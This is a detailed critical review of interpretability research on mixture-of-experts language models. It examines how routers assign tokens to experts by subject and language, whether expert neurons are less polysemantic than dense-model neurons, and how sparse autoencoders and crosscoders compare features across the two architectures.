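More than 90 percent of the tokens the expert handles are not medical, and a researcher can't tell from the count what they are without labels for them too. Nor can the researcher tell what the expert does with medical tokens. It might recall drug doses or only join up the fragments of long words. For this reason, Herbst and colleagues separately measure which text the router sends to an expert and which words the expert's output promotes. A routing count can show that an expert is associated with a label someone chose in advance, and the studies below differ a good deal in how they chose their labels.

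### From Mixtral to DeepSeek-V3

When developers release an open MoE model, they often compare which experts it uses for different kinds of text, but their results disagree. According to Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, the 2024 reports on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 show that text from different domains activates markedly different experts, while the 2024 report on Mixtral shows little specialisation. OLMoE's developers also measured which vocabulary each expert receives and which experts tend to activate together.

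The paper on OpenMoE, another 2024 model, describes "context-independent specialisation", in which the choice of expert depends mainly on the token itself and little on the surrounding text. This limits specialisation by topic. If routing depended only on the token, "cell" would go to the same experts in a biology lesson and in a report on prisons, and routing could differ between two topics only as far as their vocabularies differ.

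Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that both results come from how the models were trained. They think Mixtral's experts probably began as copies of a single dense layer, a method called sparse upcycling, and that OpenMoE was not trained for long enough. They didn't test either explanation. They also followed the word "apple" through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in an everyday context and a programming context. The two uses shared most of their experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. A six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. These are only two examples, but they show that context can affect routing in a more recent model.

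The number of experts probably also matters. A balanced router sends a quarter of all tokens to each of Mixtral's 8 experts but only an eighth to each of OLMoE's 64, so each Mixtral expert has to cover more subjects.

The batch over which developers balance the load has a more direct effect. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu et al., 2025) as showing that a model uses the same experts for different topics when developers balance within small microbatches, and that balancing over the large global batch preserves specialisation. So a model may show no specialisation by topic because of a detail in its training code, and a negative result for one model is weak evidence about MoE models in general.

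### Experts that every subject uses

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that specialisation is much rarer than people assume. They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each question they recorded the router's weights, by default at the last token only. They averaged the weights within each domain and took the $k$ experts with the highest averages. They then compared pairs of domains by the Jaccard similarity of their sets of experts, which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either.

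The average similarity was 0.87 in all three models. Two sets of eight experts that share seven have a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78. A typical pair of domains in OLMoE and Qwen3 therefore had seven or eight of their top eight experts in common. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had the same average, even though it has two shared experts that are meant to handle the common work.

Wang, Xu and colleagues then looked for a "standing committee" of experts in each layer. A candidate had to be among the top $k$ in more than 80 percent of the domains, meaning at least eight of the nine. They kept the candidates with the best trade-offs between a high average rank and a rank that varied little across domains. The committees had one to five members. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5 percent of the routing weight.

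The abstract says that the committee "consistently captures the majority of routing mass", but the layer-by-layer results don't bear this out:

| Model | Experts | $k$ | Measured Gini coefficient | $1 - k/E$ | Layers where the committee holds over half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 0.896 | 0.875 | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.921 | 0.906 | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 5 of 48 |

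The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all experts have equal weight to nearly 1 when one expert has all of it. If a layer with $E$ experts always gave equal weight to the same $k$ and none to the rest, the coefficient would be exactly $1 - k/E$. The measured values are barely higher than this, and Qwen3 has the highest because it has the smallest routing ratio, $k/E$. The coefficient therefore adds little to the similarity result, although Wang, Xu and colleagues treat the high values as separate evidence of centralisation and infer from Qwen3's value that larger pools of experts strengthen it.

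The committees' shares are also close to what their size implies. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four members filling four of the six places would have a 67 percent share, and the four-member committees have between 65.5 and 70.5 percent. The remaining finding is simply that the last token of an exam question goes to nearly the same experts whatever the subject.

The choice of the last token probably explains much of this. In every subject, that token comes just before the model names one of a few options. If all the prompts end with the same words, it may even be the same token every time. Load balancing doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the training text as a whole, and the ends of exam questions are a tiny part of that text.

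Wang, Xu and colleagues checked whether the committees were specific to exams by running DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples of web text. They grouped the samples by language, so the check doesn't test whether committees persist across subjects in ordinary prose. Small committees appeared again, with 12 to 66 percent of the weight, but most of their experts were different. In the 14 layers with published results for both datasets, the exam and web committees share one expert in eight layers and none in the other six. Random committees of the same sizes would share only about one expert in total across the 14 layers, so some experts do seem to be widely useful.

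The committee's membership also changes with $k$, the number of experts active for each token. When the researchers ran OLMoE with six active experts instead of eight, only 39 percent of the original members remained. With four, 17 percent remained, and with 12 or 16, fewer than 30 percent did.

In their case study of individual tokens, words such as "which", "what", "suppose", "the" and "in" repeatedly went to the same committee experts in at least three domains. Chemical symbols, biomedical identifiers and financial jargon went to many different experts depending on context. The committee experts may therefore specialise by function rather than topic.

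Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, also conclude that most experts show little preference for a domain. They compared emotional dialogue from a television show, MMLU, and school maths problems in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE. These datasets differ in format and task as well as subject, so a difference in routing could come from any of the three. Their score for expert $i$ in domain $D$ is

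$$S_i(D) = \big(1 - H_i(D)\big)\,A_i(D)$$

where $A_i$ is the share of inputs that activate the expert and $H_i$ is the average of $-p\log p$ for its gate weight $p$. They intend a high score to mean that the router selects the expert often and with certainty.

This score is hard to use as evidence of specialisation. An expert that runs with high certainty on every input scores high in all three domains, although it isn't specialised in any of them. The certainty term is also odd, because $-p\log p$ is small both near 0 and near 1. With natural logarithms it is 0.08 for a gate weight of 0.02 and 0.09 for a weight of 0.9, so an expert that barely contributes counts as slightly more "certain" than one that dominates. Hu and colleagues interpret unusually *low* scores as signs of specialisation, which contradicts their definition. Their finding that Mixtral has the most pronounced specialists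 depends on this interpretation, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result for that model.

The researchers also identify "driver experts", whose routing scores change the model's output most when perturbed. In MMLU, driver experts are associated with tokens such as "what", "how" and "because", and domain experts with tokens such as "treaty" and "hypertension". This resembles the split between committee and peripheral experts. The distinction between driver and domain experts is less clear in the maths problems, because "sum" and "average" appear in both lists.

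### Languages

Routing differs much more clearly between languages than between subjects. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the subject fixed while changing the language by using FLORES-200, which contains the same passages in many languages. They ran English and 12 other languages through Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. For each passage and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over all the tokens and compared the result with the average for the English version. They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and corrected for routers concentrating their probabilities on fewer experts in later layers.

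Routing for other languages diverged from routing for English more in the first and last layers than in the middle ones, forming a U-shaped curve. So in the middle layers, a passage about volcanoes uses similar experts in French and in English. The curve was clearest in Qwen3. In OLMoE, which its developers trained for English only, it appeared for French and Chinese but not for most of the other languages. Phi-3.5-MoE followed the curve only from its third layer onward, because its first layer sends every language to the same few experts.

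Languages that a model understands poorly don't converge on the shared experts. For Bambara, where the models' accuracy on reading questions is close to chance, routing stays far from English at every depth. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between a language's routing divergence from English and the model's reading accuracy in it was between −0.80 and −0.95. It was weaker in gpt-oss-20b, between −0.40 and −0.60. Related languages also use similar experts, but Bandarkar and colleagues say this accounts for only a small part of the correlation.

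They then compared general English text with English medical and mathematical text. The differences were largest in the middle layers, the reverse of the pattern for languages, and were smaller than those between languages. Experts therefore specialise by subject in the same part of the network where languages share experts. The comparison averages over every token in a passage, which may be why it found differences that don't appear at the last token of an exam question.

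To find experts that specialise, Bandarkar and colleagues calculated how much more often the router selects each expert on one kind of text than on general English. If it selects an expert for 40 percent of maths tokens and 5 percent of general ones, the difference is 0.35. Most experts had differences near zero, and a few had large positive ones. No expert in any of the four models had a difference of 0.3 or more both on text in other languages and on maths or medical text.

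Bandarkar and colleagues found no expert in both the language set and the task set in any of four models, which they call a very convincing sign that language and task ability are separate. The result is still informative, but a strict threshold selects few experts, and two small sets can easily have none in common. For a later experiment on maths in Qwen3, they selected 22 of the 3,584 experts in 28 layers. If 100 of the 3,584 were language experts, random selections of 22 and 100 would share fewer than one expert on average. A strict threshold would also leave an expert that moderately favours both Swahili and algebra out of both sets.

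*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found the same layer pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B by counting how often experts were selected instead of averaging probabilities. Languages from the same family or with similar scripts, such as Russian and Ukrainian or Japanese and Chinese, had similar routing.

They also looked for experts that mainly serve one language. If $p^{(\ell)}$ is the share of tokens in language $\ell$ that reach an expert, its association with that language is

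$$W^{(\ell)} = \frac{p^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell'} p^{(\ell')}}$$

and the expert is "exclusive" to the language if $W^{(\ell)}$ exceeds a threshold. Exclusive experts were common in early and late layers and rare in the middle. English and Chinese had the most. Swahili and Bengali, which have little training data, had more than languages such as French and German, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these weaker languages are less well integrated into the shared experts.

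The choice of languages may explain part of this difference. The sample of ten includes both Spanish and French, which are closely related, but no close relative of Swahili or Bengali. Suppose an expert receives 30 percent of Swahili tokens and 2 percent of the tokens in each of the other nine languages. Its association with Swahili is 0.30/0.48, or 0.63. If another expert receives 30 percent of both Spanish and French tokens and 2 percent of the tokens in each of the other eight, its association with each is only 0.39. Arabic and Korean also have no close relative in the sample, but the study counts them as high-resource, so the choice of languages can't be the whole explanation.

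Load balancing may explain why languages stand out. Most training text is English, so the router has to spread English over many experts, but it can send a rare language to just a few without upsetting the balance. Consistent with this, Bandarkar and colleagues found that two tokens from the same passage were more likely to share experts if the passage was not in English, especially in the last layers.

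### Similar vectors use similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick started from the router's input instead of human labels. They ran 16 web texts through five models. For every pair of tokens in each model's middle layer, they measured the distance between the vectors that reach the router and the distance between the resulting router scores. Both distances are root-mean-square differences over the coordinates.

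In a plot of the distance between two tokens' vectors against the distance between their scores, the points formed a triangle. Pairs with nearly identical vectors all had nearly identical scores, as the bound on score differences predicts, while pairs with distant vectors had anything from very similar to very different scores. A few outliers came from the first token of each text, which tends to have an unusually large vector. Because distant tokens can get similar scores, a routing count can include quite different inputs.

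The same relation held for whole texts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took 100 general web texts and 100 mathematical ones, averaged the token vectors in each, and counted how often each expert ran. Texts with similar averages used much the same experts. A general text and a mathematical one tended to have less similar averages than two texts from the same collection, which explains why developers see specialisation when they compare broad domains. In some of the models, however, dissimilar texts again sometimes used the same experts.

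### Solutions to the same problem

A finer comparison gave a more surprising result. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 problems from a February 2025 mathematics competition, and recorded which experts each solution activates. For a solution $s$, let $T_s$ be the smallest set of most-used experts that accounts for at least 80 percent of all expert selections in a layer. The overlap between two solutions is

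$$\text{overlap}(s, s') = \frac{|T_s \cap T_{s'}|}{|T_s \cup T_{s'}|}$$

For example, suppose a layer has five experts and one solution uses them in the proportions 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The first three add up to 0.85, so they form its set. If another solution has the proportions 0.35, 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05, its set is experts 1, 3 and 4. Four experts appear in at least one of the sets and two appear in both, so the overlap is 50 percent.

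Solutions overlapped by about 60 percent both when different models solved the same problem and when the same model solved different problems. Two attempts at the same problem by the same model overlapped much more. This gap appeared in every layer of all three MoE models that the researchers used for the measurement.

In each comparison, a single MoE model processes both solutions, whoever wrote them. The abstract refers to overlap "between different models answering the same question", which could suggest that the experiment compares the experts each model used to solve the problem, but expert 5 in one model has no connection to expert 5 in another. The experiment shows that changing the author of a solution alters its routing about as much as changing the problem. Authors can differ in wording, notation, length and method, and the experiment doesn't separate these. Since every text is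 a solution to a competition problem, it also can't show whether mathematics and history use different experts.

The 60 percent overlap means little by itself, and the comparison between the conditions is more informative. Two random sets that each contain a fraction $f$ of the experts would have an expected overlap of roughly $f/(2-f)$. That is 33 percent if it takes half of the experts to reach 80 percent of selections, and 60 percent if it takes three quarters.

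### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Most of the studies above record routing while the model reads existing text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested whether routing on a prompt predicts routing on the answer. They gave Ling-mini, an open MoE model, three kinds of paired requests: to explain two different concepts in the same style, to explain one concept in plain and in mathematical language, and to solve competition problems in different languages. While the model read the prompts, expert use was nearly identical within each pair. Once it began to write, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and dropped sharply for others, and routing on the prompts did not predict which.

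Paired prompts of this kind resemble each other, so their similar routing is unsurprising. The result still matters for identifying which experts a model uses for a task, because a long answer may contain far more tokens than the question.

The most extreme case was in gpt-oss-20b. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave it a difficult 411-token exam question and a 2,500-token encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. In the later layers, the two texts activated the same set of experts. As the model wrote its answer to the exam question, the experts it used became less like those it had used for the Wimbledon passage.

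To test how general this was, the researchers kept only the 12 of 32 experts in each late layer that were used most on a single handwritten paragraph, and deleted the rest. With up to two layers reduced this way, the model's prediction error on prompts from four different topics rose by less than 10 percent. It rose substantially on text that included answers, so the deleted experts did contribute.

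Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect the effect comes from how gpt-oss-20b starts its answers. Whatever the request, the model begins with a fixed marker and then a stock phrase such as "We need to", and its last layers may already be preparing that opening while processing the prompt. The effect weakened when they removed the chat formatting, and it didn't appear in an ERNIE model that doesn't produce a reasoning trace. In models without the effect, they produced a similar one by repeating the input up to 12 times, which strengthened the direction shared by all the token vectors.

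If this explanation is right, late-layer routing can depend more on the text the model is about to produce than on the text it has just processed. This would also help explain the standing committees. At the end of a multiple-choice question, the model is about to produce an answer in the same form whatever the subject, so a chemistry question and a law question may go to the same late-layer experts even if their texts went to different experts earlier.

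## Single neurons in experts and in dense models

To test the content claim, that each neuron inside an expert encodes one concept, researchers have to examine the neurons rather than routing counts. Herbst and colleagues examined neurons in six MoE models and six dense ones to find out whether sparse routing reduces superposition in real language models, as it does in the toy models of Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson. They concluded that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers, and that the difference grows as routing becomes sparser.

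### How k-sparse probing works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. A probe that can use thousands of neurons may succeed even if no single neuron is informative. Herbst and colleagues therefore used k-sparse probing, which limits the probe to a few neurons and comes from a 2023 paper by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues. Let $q$ be the number of neurons the probe may use, since $k$ already stands for the number of active experts.

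The researcher chooses a concept, such as "this token is inside a mathematical formula", and collects tokens that have the property ($y = 1$) and tokens that don't ($y = 0$). The model processes all of them, and the researcher records the activation $h_j$ of every neuron in one layer or one expert. Each neuron gets a score for how much its average activation differs between the two groups:

$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\big|$$

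The researcher keeps the $q$ neurons with the highest scores, trains a logistic regression on their activations, and tests it on tokens that it hasn't seen. The result is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true positives that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

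Herbst and colleagues take a high score at $q = 1$ as a sign of a monosemantic neuron, because a single neuron is then enough to detect the concept. If the score starts low and rises with $q$, they take the concept to be spread over many neurons.

Both readings can be wrong. The ranking uses average activations, so it can miss the best neuron. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 on 40 percent of the positive tokens and 0 on all other tokens, while another has an activation of 1 on every positive token and 0 on every negative one. The first has the larger difference in means, 2 against 1, so the probe uses it at $q = 1$ and gets an F1 score of 0.57, although the second would have given a score of 1.

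A polysemantic neuron can also get a high score. For example, a neuron might fire for both weights of flour and names of fish. If the test contrasts flour only with other words from cake recipes, the negative examples include no fish, and the neuron gets a perfect score. The probe shows that a neuron can detect a concept within a particular collection of text, but not that it responds only to that concept.

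### What Herbst and colleagues found

The study used 58 concepts. Sixteen are parts of speech, such as noun and adverb. Twelve concern LaTeX documents, such as whether a token is in a superscript or an abstract, and twenty concern computer code, such as whether a token is in a comment or a loop. The other ten are surface properties of text, such as containing a digit or starting with a capital letter. Simple pattern-matching rules identify all the concepts except the parts of speech.

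None of these concepts is a subject like anatomy or tax law, and many are common. Theory predicts that superposition affects rare features most, so the study may have tested the concepts most likely to have neurons of their own in any model.

For each concept, Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens, half positive and half negative. They trained probes with $q$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 on every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoE models, then reported the best layer or expert for each concept. Each expert's probe used only the tokens the router sent to that expert. They used three quarters of the tokens for training and the rest for testing.

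MoE models did better than dense models of similar active size in every comparison and in all four categories of concept. The gap was widest at $q = 1$, where experts often had nearly perfect scores. Scores also varied less between concepts in MoE models, while dense models represented a few concepts poorly.

The paper plots the scores but doesn't tabulate them. Judging by the scales of its charts, averages in the main comparison lie between roughly 0.8 and 1, even at $q = 1$. A single neuron in a dense model therefore detects the typical concept on this list fairly well, and the advantage of experts is at most about 0.2.

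OLMoE-1B-7B activates about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, yet it also scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many. Herbst and colleagues consider this strong evidence that sparse routing matters more than raw capacity. They also found that scores rose as the routing ratio fell, from 0.25 in Mixtral-8x7B to about 0.06 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Herbst and colleagues became more cautious about the cause of polysemanticity between versions of their paper. In the April 2026 preprint, they call polysemanticity "a direct function of the routing sparsity", while in the ICML proceedings they report "a systematic relationship".

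### More experts mean more attempts

Choosing the best result favours the model with more candidates. A dense model has one probe per layer for each concept and value of $q$, while an MoE model has one for every expert in every layer. Multiplying out the layer counts and widths that Herbst and colleagues list gives the following totals:

| MoE model | Routing ratio | Probes | Neurons (millions) | Dense counterpart | Probes | Neurons (millions) |
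|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 3.7 | pythia-12b | 36 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 768 | 2.2 | Ministral-3-3B | 26 | 0.24 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.13 | 1,024 | 1.0 | OLMo-1B | 16 | 0.13 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 0.09 | 1,848 | 2.8 | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.23 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.06 | 3,055 | 4.7 | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 | 4.7 | Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0.35 |

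(The counts assume that every layer of an MoE model has experts, so they are slightly too high for a model with some dense layers.)

The MoE models have 5 to 20 times as many neurons as their dense counterparts and 7 to 171 times as many probes. At $q = 1$ the number of probes matters more, because each probe uses only the top-ranked neuron in its layer or expert. If the ranking picks a poor neuron in one expert, it may still pick a good one in one of the hundreds of others.

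Comparing OLMoE with OLMo-7B doesn't solve this problem. The two models have similar total parameter counts, but OLMoE has three times as many neurons (1.05 million against 0.35 million) and 32 times as many probes (1,024 against 32).

An expert's score is also noisier, because it comes from fewer tokens. With even routing, an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves about 78 for the test, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer.

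Suppose that one neuron could classify 90 percent of tokens correctly in every layer of every dense model and in every expert, so that there was no real difference between them. A Qwen3 expert would still have a 1 in 3,700 chance of getting all 78 test tokens right by luck, and with 6,144 experts, the chance that at least one would do so is about 80 percent. The best of 36 dense layers would get only about 92 percent right, compared with about 95 percent for the best expert in Mixtral and 97 percent in OLMoE. The best scores would therefore appear to improve as routing became sparser.

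This is only an illustration, since it treats errors as independent and real experts are not equally good. The actual bias also depends on how the researchers chose the best expert, and the paper describes a training set and a test set but no separate set for this choice. But the chart comparing routing ratios has a scale from 0.90 to 1.00, so a bias of a few hundredths would matter. The number of probes also rises each time the routing ratio falls, so the study can't separate the effect of sparse routing from that of a larger search.

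### The router has already sorted the tokens

Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a "coarse filter" on tokens before they reach the probe. There is a good argument for testing an expert only on the tokens it receives, because its neurons never run on any others and so don't have to distinguish the concept from anything in them. If the router sends no chess text to an expert, its flour neuron can't respond to castling.

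The filter does change what the F1 score means, though. The 5,000 tokens are half positive, but those that reach a particular expert may not be. If a share $p$ of them are positive, a probe that always answers "yes" has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A classifier that labels every token positive gets an F1 score of 0.67 when half the tokens are positive and 0.95 when 90 percent are. An expert that receives mostly mathematical tokens could therefore score nearly perfectly for "inside a formula" even if none of its neurons carried any information about it. Picking the best expert makes such cases more likely to appear in the results. They would support the claim that the router sends tokens of one kind to the same expert, but they would not be evidence about neurons.

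The paper's method description and probe appendices don't report the class balance after filtering or a minimum number of tokens per expert. Without the class balance, readers can't tell how much better a score of 0.95 is than always answering "yes".

Filtering can also change the score when the neurons are identical. Suppose a dense layer has ten neurons that each respond only to a different tenth of all nouns, such as place names or tools. At $q = 1$ the probe finds a tenth of the nouns, for an F1 score of 0.18, while at $q = 10$ it finds them all and scores 1. Now suppose each neuron is in a separate expert, and the router sends each expert its own kind of noun along with some other words. Every expert then gets a perfect score at $q = 1$, although no neuron has become more specific.

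In a dense model, a dedicated neuron with a perfect score for "noun" detects every noun, but in an MoE model, a neuron with a perfect score on the tokens its expert receives detects only the nouns that the router sends there. If that is 30 percent of all nouns, the neuron's F1 score over all tokens can be at most 0.46.

In an appendix, Herbst and colleagues counted the experts in each layer that scored within 95 percent of the best one for each concept. In OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, the chart of these counts extends to about 40. This suggests that many experts can often detect the same concept, which would conflict with the partition claim even if every neuron involved were monosemantic.

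### What a controlled comparison would need

The models also differ in ways unrelated to routing. Mixtral is the only model with a ratio of 0.25, so the high end of the trend depends on it alone. It is also the only model that Herbst and colleagues ran with weights compressed to 8 bits. Its dense counterpart, pythia-12b, has GELU neurons, which lack the elementwise product that the other models use. Only two of the six pairs matched by active size come from the same model family.

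A cleaner experiment would train dense and MoE models on the same data, with several routing ratios and several random starts for each. It would compare equal numbers of dense layers and experts, or correct for the difference, and choose the best ones using tokens not included in the final test. To isolate the effect of the router's sorting, researchers could take the tokens that reached a given expert, balance the positive and negative ones, and run the same tokens through the dense model. If the expert's neurons still did better, the sorting could not explain the difference.

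ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash provide a partial control because they have shared experts, which run on every token. If routed experts scored higher than the shared experts of the same model on all tokens but not on identical, rebalanced samples, the filter would be responsible for the advantage. Herbst and colleagues don't report separate scores for shared experts.

Suitable pairs of models are also becoming available. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, trained a dense model and a standard MoE, each with 19 layers, on the same 10 billion tokens of scientific text and source code, and released both. The MoE uses only 3 percent more computation per token than the dense model. Its design is unusual, with 768 experts per layer and eight neurons per expert, so results for it might not apply to larger models. Comparing the two models would also still require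 a correction for the size of the search, because the MoE has 116,736 neurons and the dense model has 8,645.

### Whether dense models hold the same information

Even if expert neurons are more specific, the dense model may contain the same features in a form that single neurons don't reveal. The probes partly support this. As $q$ increases, the dense models' scores recover and the gap narrows, so much of the information that a single dense neuron lacks is available from a few dozen neurons together.

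A score that rises with $q$ doesn't establish that dense neurons are polysemantic, because the ten noun neurons above also give one, although each responds to just one kind of noun. To tell whether a broad concept is spread over mixed neurons or divided among specific ones, a researcher has to check what else each neuron responds to.

SAEs are another way to look for features that don't line up with neurons. Mankash and colleagues used them on the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream. They first measured how readable this vector's individual coordinates are. The coordinates are the layer's outputs, not its neurons, so this test differs from that of Herbst and colleagues.

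For each coordinate, a language model described what 20 passages with high activations had in common, then rated how well the description fitted 20 more. Because a vague description fits almost anything, the researchers also rated a description borrowed from another coordinate. If $r$ is the score of the right description and $b$ the score of the borrowed one, the specificity is

$$\frac{r-b}{1-b}$$

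| Model and representation | $r$ | $b$ | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, original coordinates | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Dense, after a random rotation | 0.567 | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| Dense, SAE latents | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 |
| Standard MoE, original coordinates | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| Standard MoE, after a random rotation | 0.633 | 0.484 | 0.289 |

The standard MoE has the higher raw score but the lower specificity, because a description of one coordinate fits others nearly as well. Rotating the coordinates at random makes little difference in either model, as we should expect in a space where no axis is special. These results are compatible with those of Herbst and colleagues, because an expert could have perfectly monosemantic neurons and still write each one's output along a direction that involves hundreds of coordinates.

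In the dense model, SAE latents are more specific than individual coordinates, so the layers produce more readable directions than the coordinates suggest. Each SAE had 12,288 latents, with 38 active for each token. Mankash and colleagues trained SAEs only on the dense model and on a new architecture of their own, not on the standard MoE, so we can't tell from their results whether an SAE would find the same features in a dense model and a standard MoE, or find them more easily in one of the two. They also evaluated only one trained model of each kind.

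### A shared dictionary for two models

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared the features of the two architectures directly. They trained a dense model and an MoE, with five layers each and equal active parameters, on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. They then trained a crosscoder, a kind of SAE with one dictionary for both models, on the outputs of the third layer. If latent $i$ has strength $f_i(x)$ on an input, the reconstruction for model $m$ is

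$$\hat{x}^m = \sum_i f_i(x)\,W_i^m$$

The strengths are the same for both models, but each model can have its own vector $W_i^m$ for a latent. A latent with a long vector in one model and a very short one in the other belongs mainly to the first. The researchers measured this as

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert W_i^{\text{dense}}\rVert - \lVert W_i^{\text{MoE}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert W_i^{\text{dense}}\rVert, \lVert W_i^{\text{MoE}}\rVert\big)} + 1\right)$$

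For example, lengths of 1 in the dense model and 0.2 in the MoE give a value of 0.9. Latents with values above 0.7 count as dense-only, those below 0.3 as MoE-only, and the rest as shared. By this measure, 18,940 latents (82 percent) were shared, 3,226 were dense-only and 910 were MoE-only.

If these numbers are right, the two models represent mostly the same features, and the dense model has more unique ones. MoE-only latents were active more often than shared ones, and dense-only latents less often. A latent that is active more often is usually broader, so the narrower features seem to be in the dense model. This seems to conflict with the abstract's conclusion that MoE models develop "more specialized, focused representations". The researchers didn't examine what any of the latents respond to, but they recommend this as future work.

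The count of shared features is also uncertain. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their vectors in the two models were almost perpendicular. The paper interprets this as a sign that the method overestimates sharing. But two models trained separately have no reason to use the same direction for the same feature, so we would expect nearly perpendicular vectors even if the features were identical.

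To correct the supposed problem, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati designated some latents in advance as shared and gave each a single vector for both models. Those latents count as shared by construction, and the paper doesn't give their number, so it isn't clear how many of the 18,940 the crosscoder discovered. Some of the other latents in the shared range had opposite directions in the two models. The values of $\Delta_i$ also didn't form three clear groups, so the totals depend on the cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7.

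The size of the activations may matter as well. The crosscoder minimises the sum of both models' squared errors, so a model with larger activations has more influence on the dictionary and tends to have longer vectors. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the activations to match. If the dense model's activations were larger, some of its apparent surplus of features would be an artefact of scale.

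*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) also uses crosscoders, but each one covers a base model and a personalised version of the same model. This avoids the problem of unrelated directions, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's representations. The comparison shows what personalisation changes within a model, but it doesn't match an MoE's features to a dense model's.

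No published study appears to have trained equivalent SAEs on a dense language model and a standard MoE with the same training data, then checked whether the same features appear in both. Until someone does, a high score for one neuron in an expert could mean either that the MoE has separated features that the dense model mixes together, or that both models have equally specific features that are easier to find once a router has divided up the text.

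## Modules inside dense models

If a dense model already groups its neurons by function, experts may only make those groups easier to find. Otherwise, any sorting in an MoE model must come from the experts and the router. Most research on this question dates from 2020 to 2024 and covers models that are small by current standards. Researchers have also used different criteria for grouping neurons or features, which can give different answers.

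### Three ways to group features

Two features co-occur if they tend to be active on the same inputs. They are close in direction if the angle between their vectors is small, which researchers usually measure by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). They have a shared effect if changing either one alters the model's output in the same way, which researchers can test only by intervening in the model.

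Here are four invented features, two from recipes and two from chess books:

| Feature | Kind of text | Vector | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heading "Ingredients" | Recipe | (2, 0, 1) | A digit |
| The start of a cooking step | Recipe | (0, 2, −1) | A capital letter |
| The heading "Players" | Chess | (2, 0, −1) | A capital letter |
| The start of a line of moves | Chess | (0, 2, 1) | A digit |

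Grouping the four features by co-occurrence within a document pairs the two recipe features and the two chess features. Grouping by direction pairs the two headings, because their cosine similarity is 0.6, while either heading has a similarity of only 0.2 or −0.2 with the features that mark the start of a line. Now suppose a later layer reads only the third coordinate, and makes a digit more likely when that coordinate is positive and a capital letter more likely when it is negative. Grouping by effect then pairs "Ingredients" with the line of moves, and "Players" with the cooking step. The three criteria therefore give three different groupings, which are the only possible ways to split four features into pairs.

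Co-occurrence also depends on the length of text. The two recipe features appear in the same documents but never on the same token.

### Image networks with branches

Much of the early support for the idea that networks might form modules without instruction came from image models. Some of these models have branches, which are sequences of layers that run in parallel and can't use each other's results until they rejoin. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) examined what the branches learn.

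The designers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, split its first two layers into two branches to train it on two processors. In the first layer, one branch learned black-and-white detectors for edges and stripes, and the other learned detectors for broad areas of colour. Voss and colleagues report the same division in retrained copies of AlexNet, in other architectures whose early layers are split, and in models trained on different photographs.

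InceptionV1, a later classifier, has nine blocks with four branches each. In one layer, all nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the probability of this would be

$$\frac{32}{256} \times \frac{31}{255} \times \dots \times \frac{24}{248} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-9}$$

In the next layer, all 30 curve-related neurons are in a branch that contains 96 of the layer's 480 neurons, which is even less likely by chance. The researchers presumably noticed these families before calculating the odds, but the probabilities are small enough to remain significant after correcting for many possible patterns.

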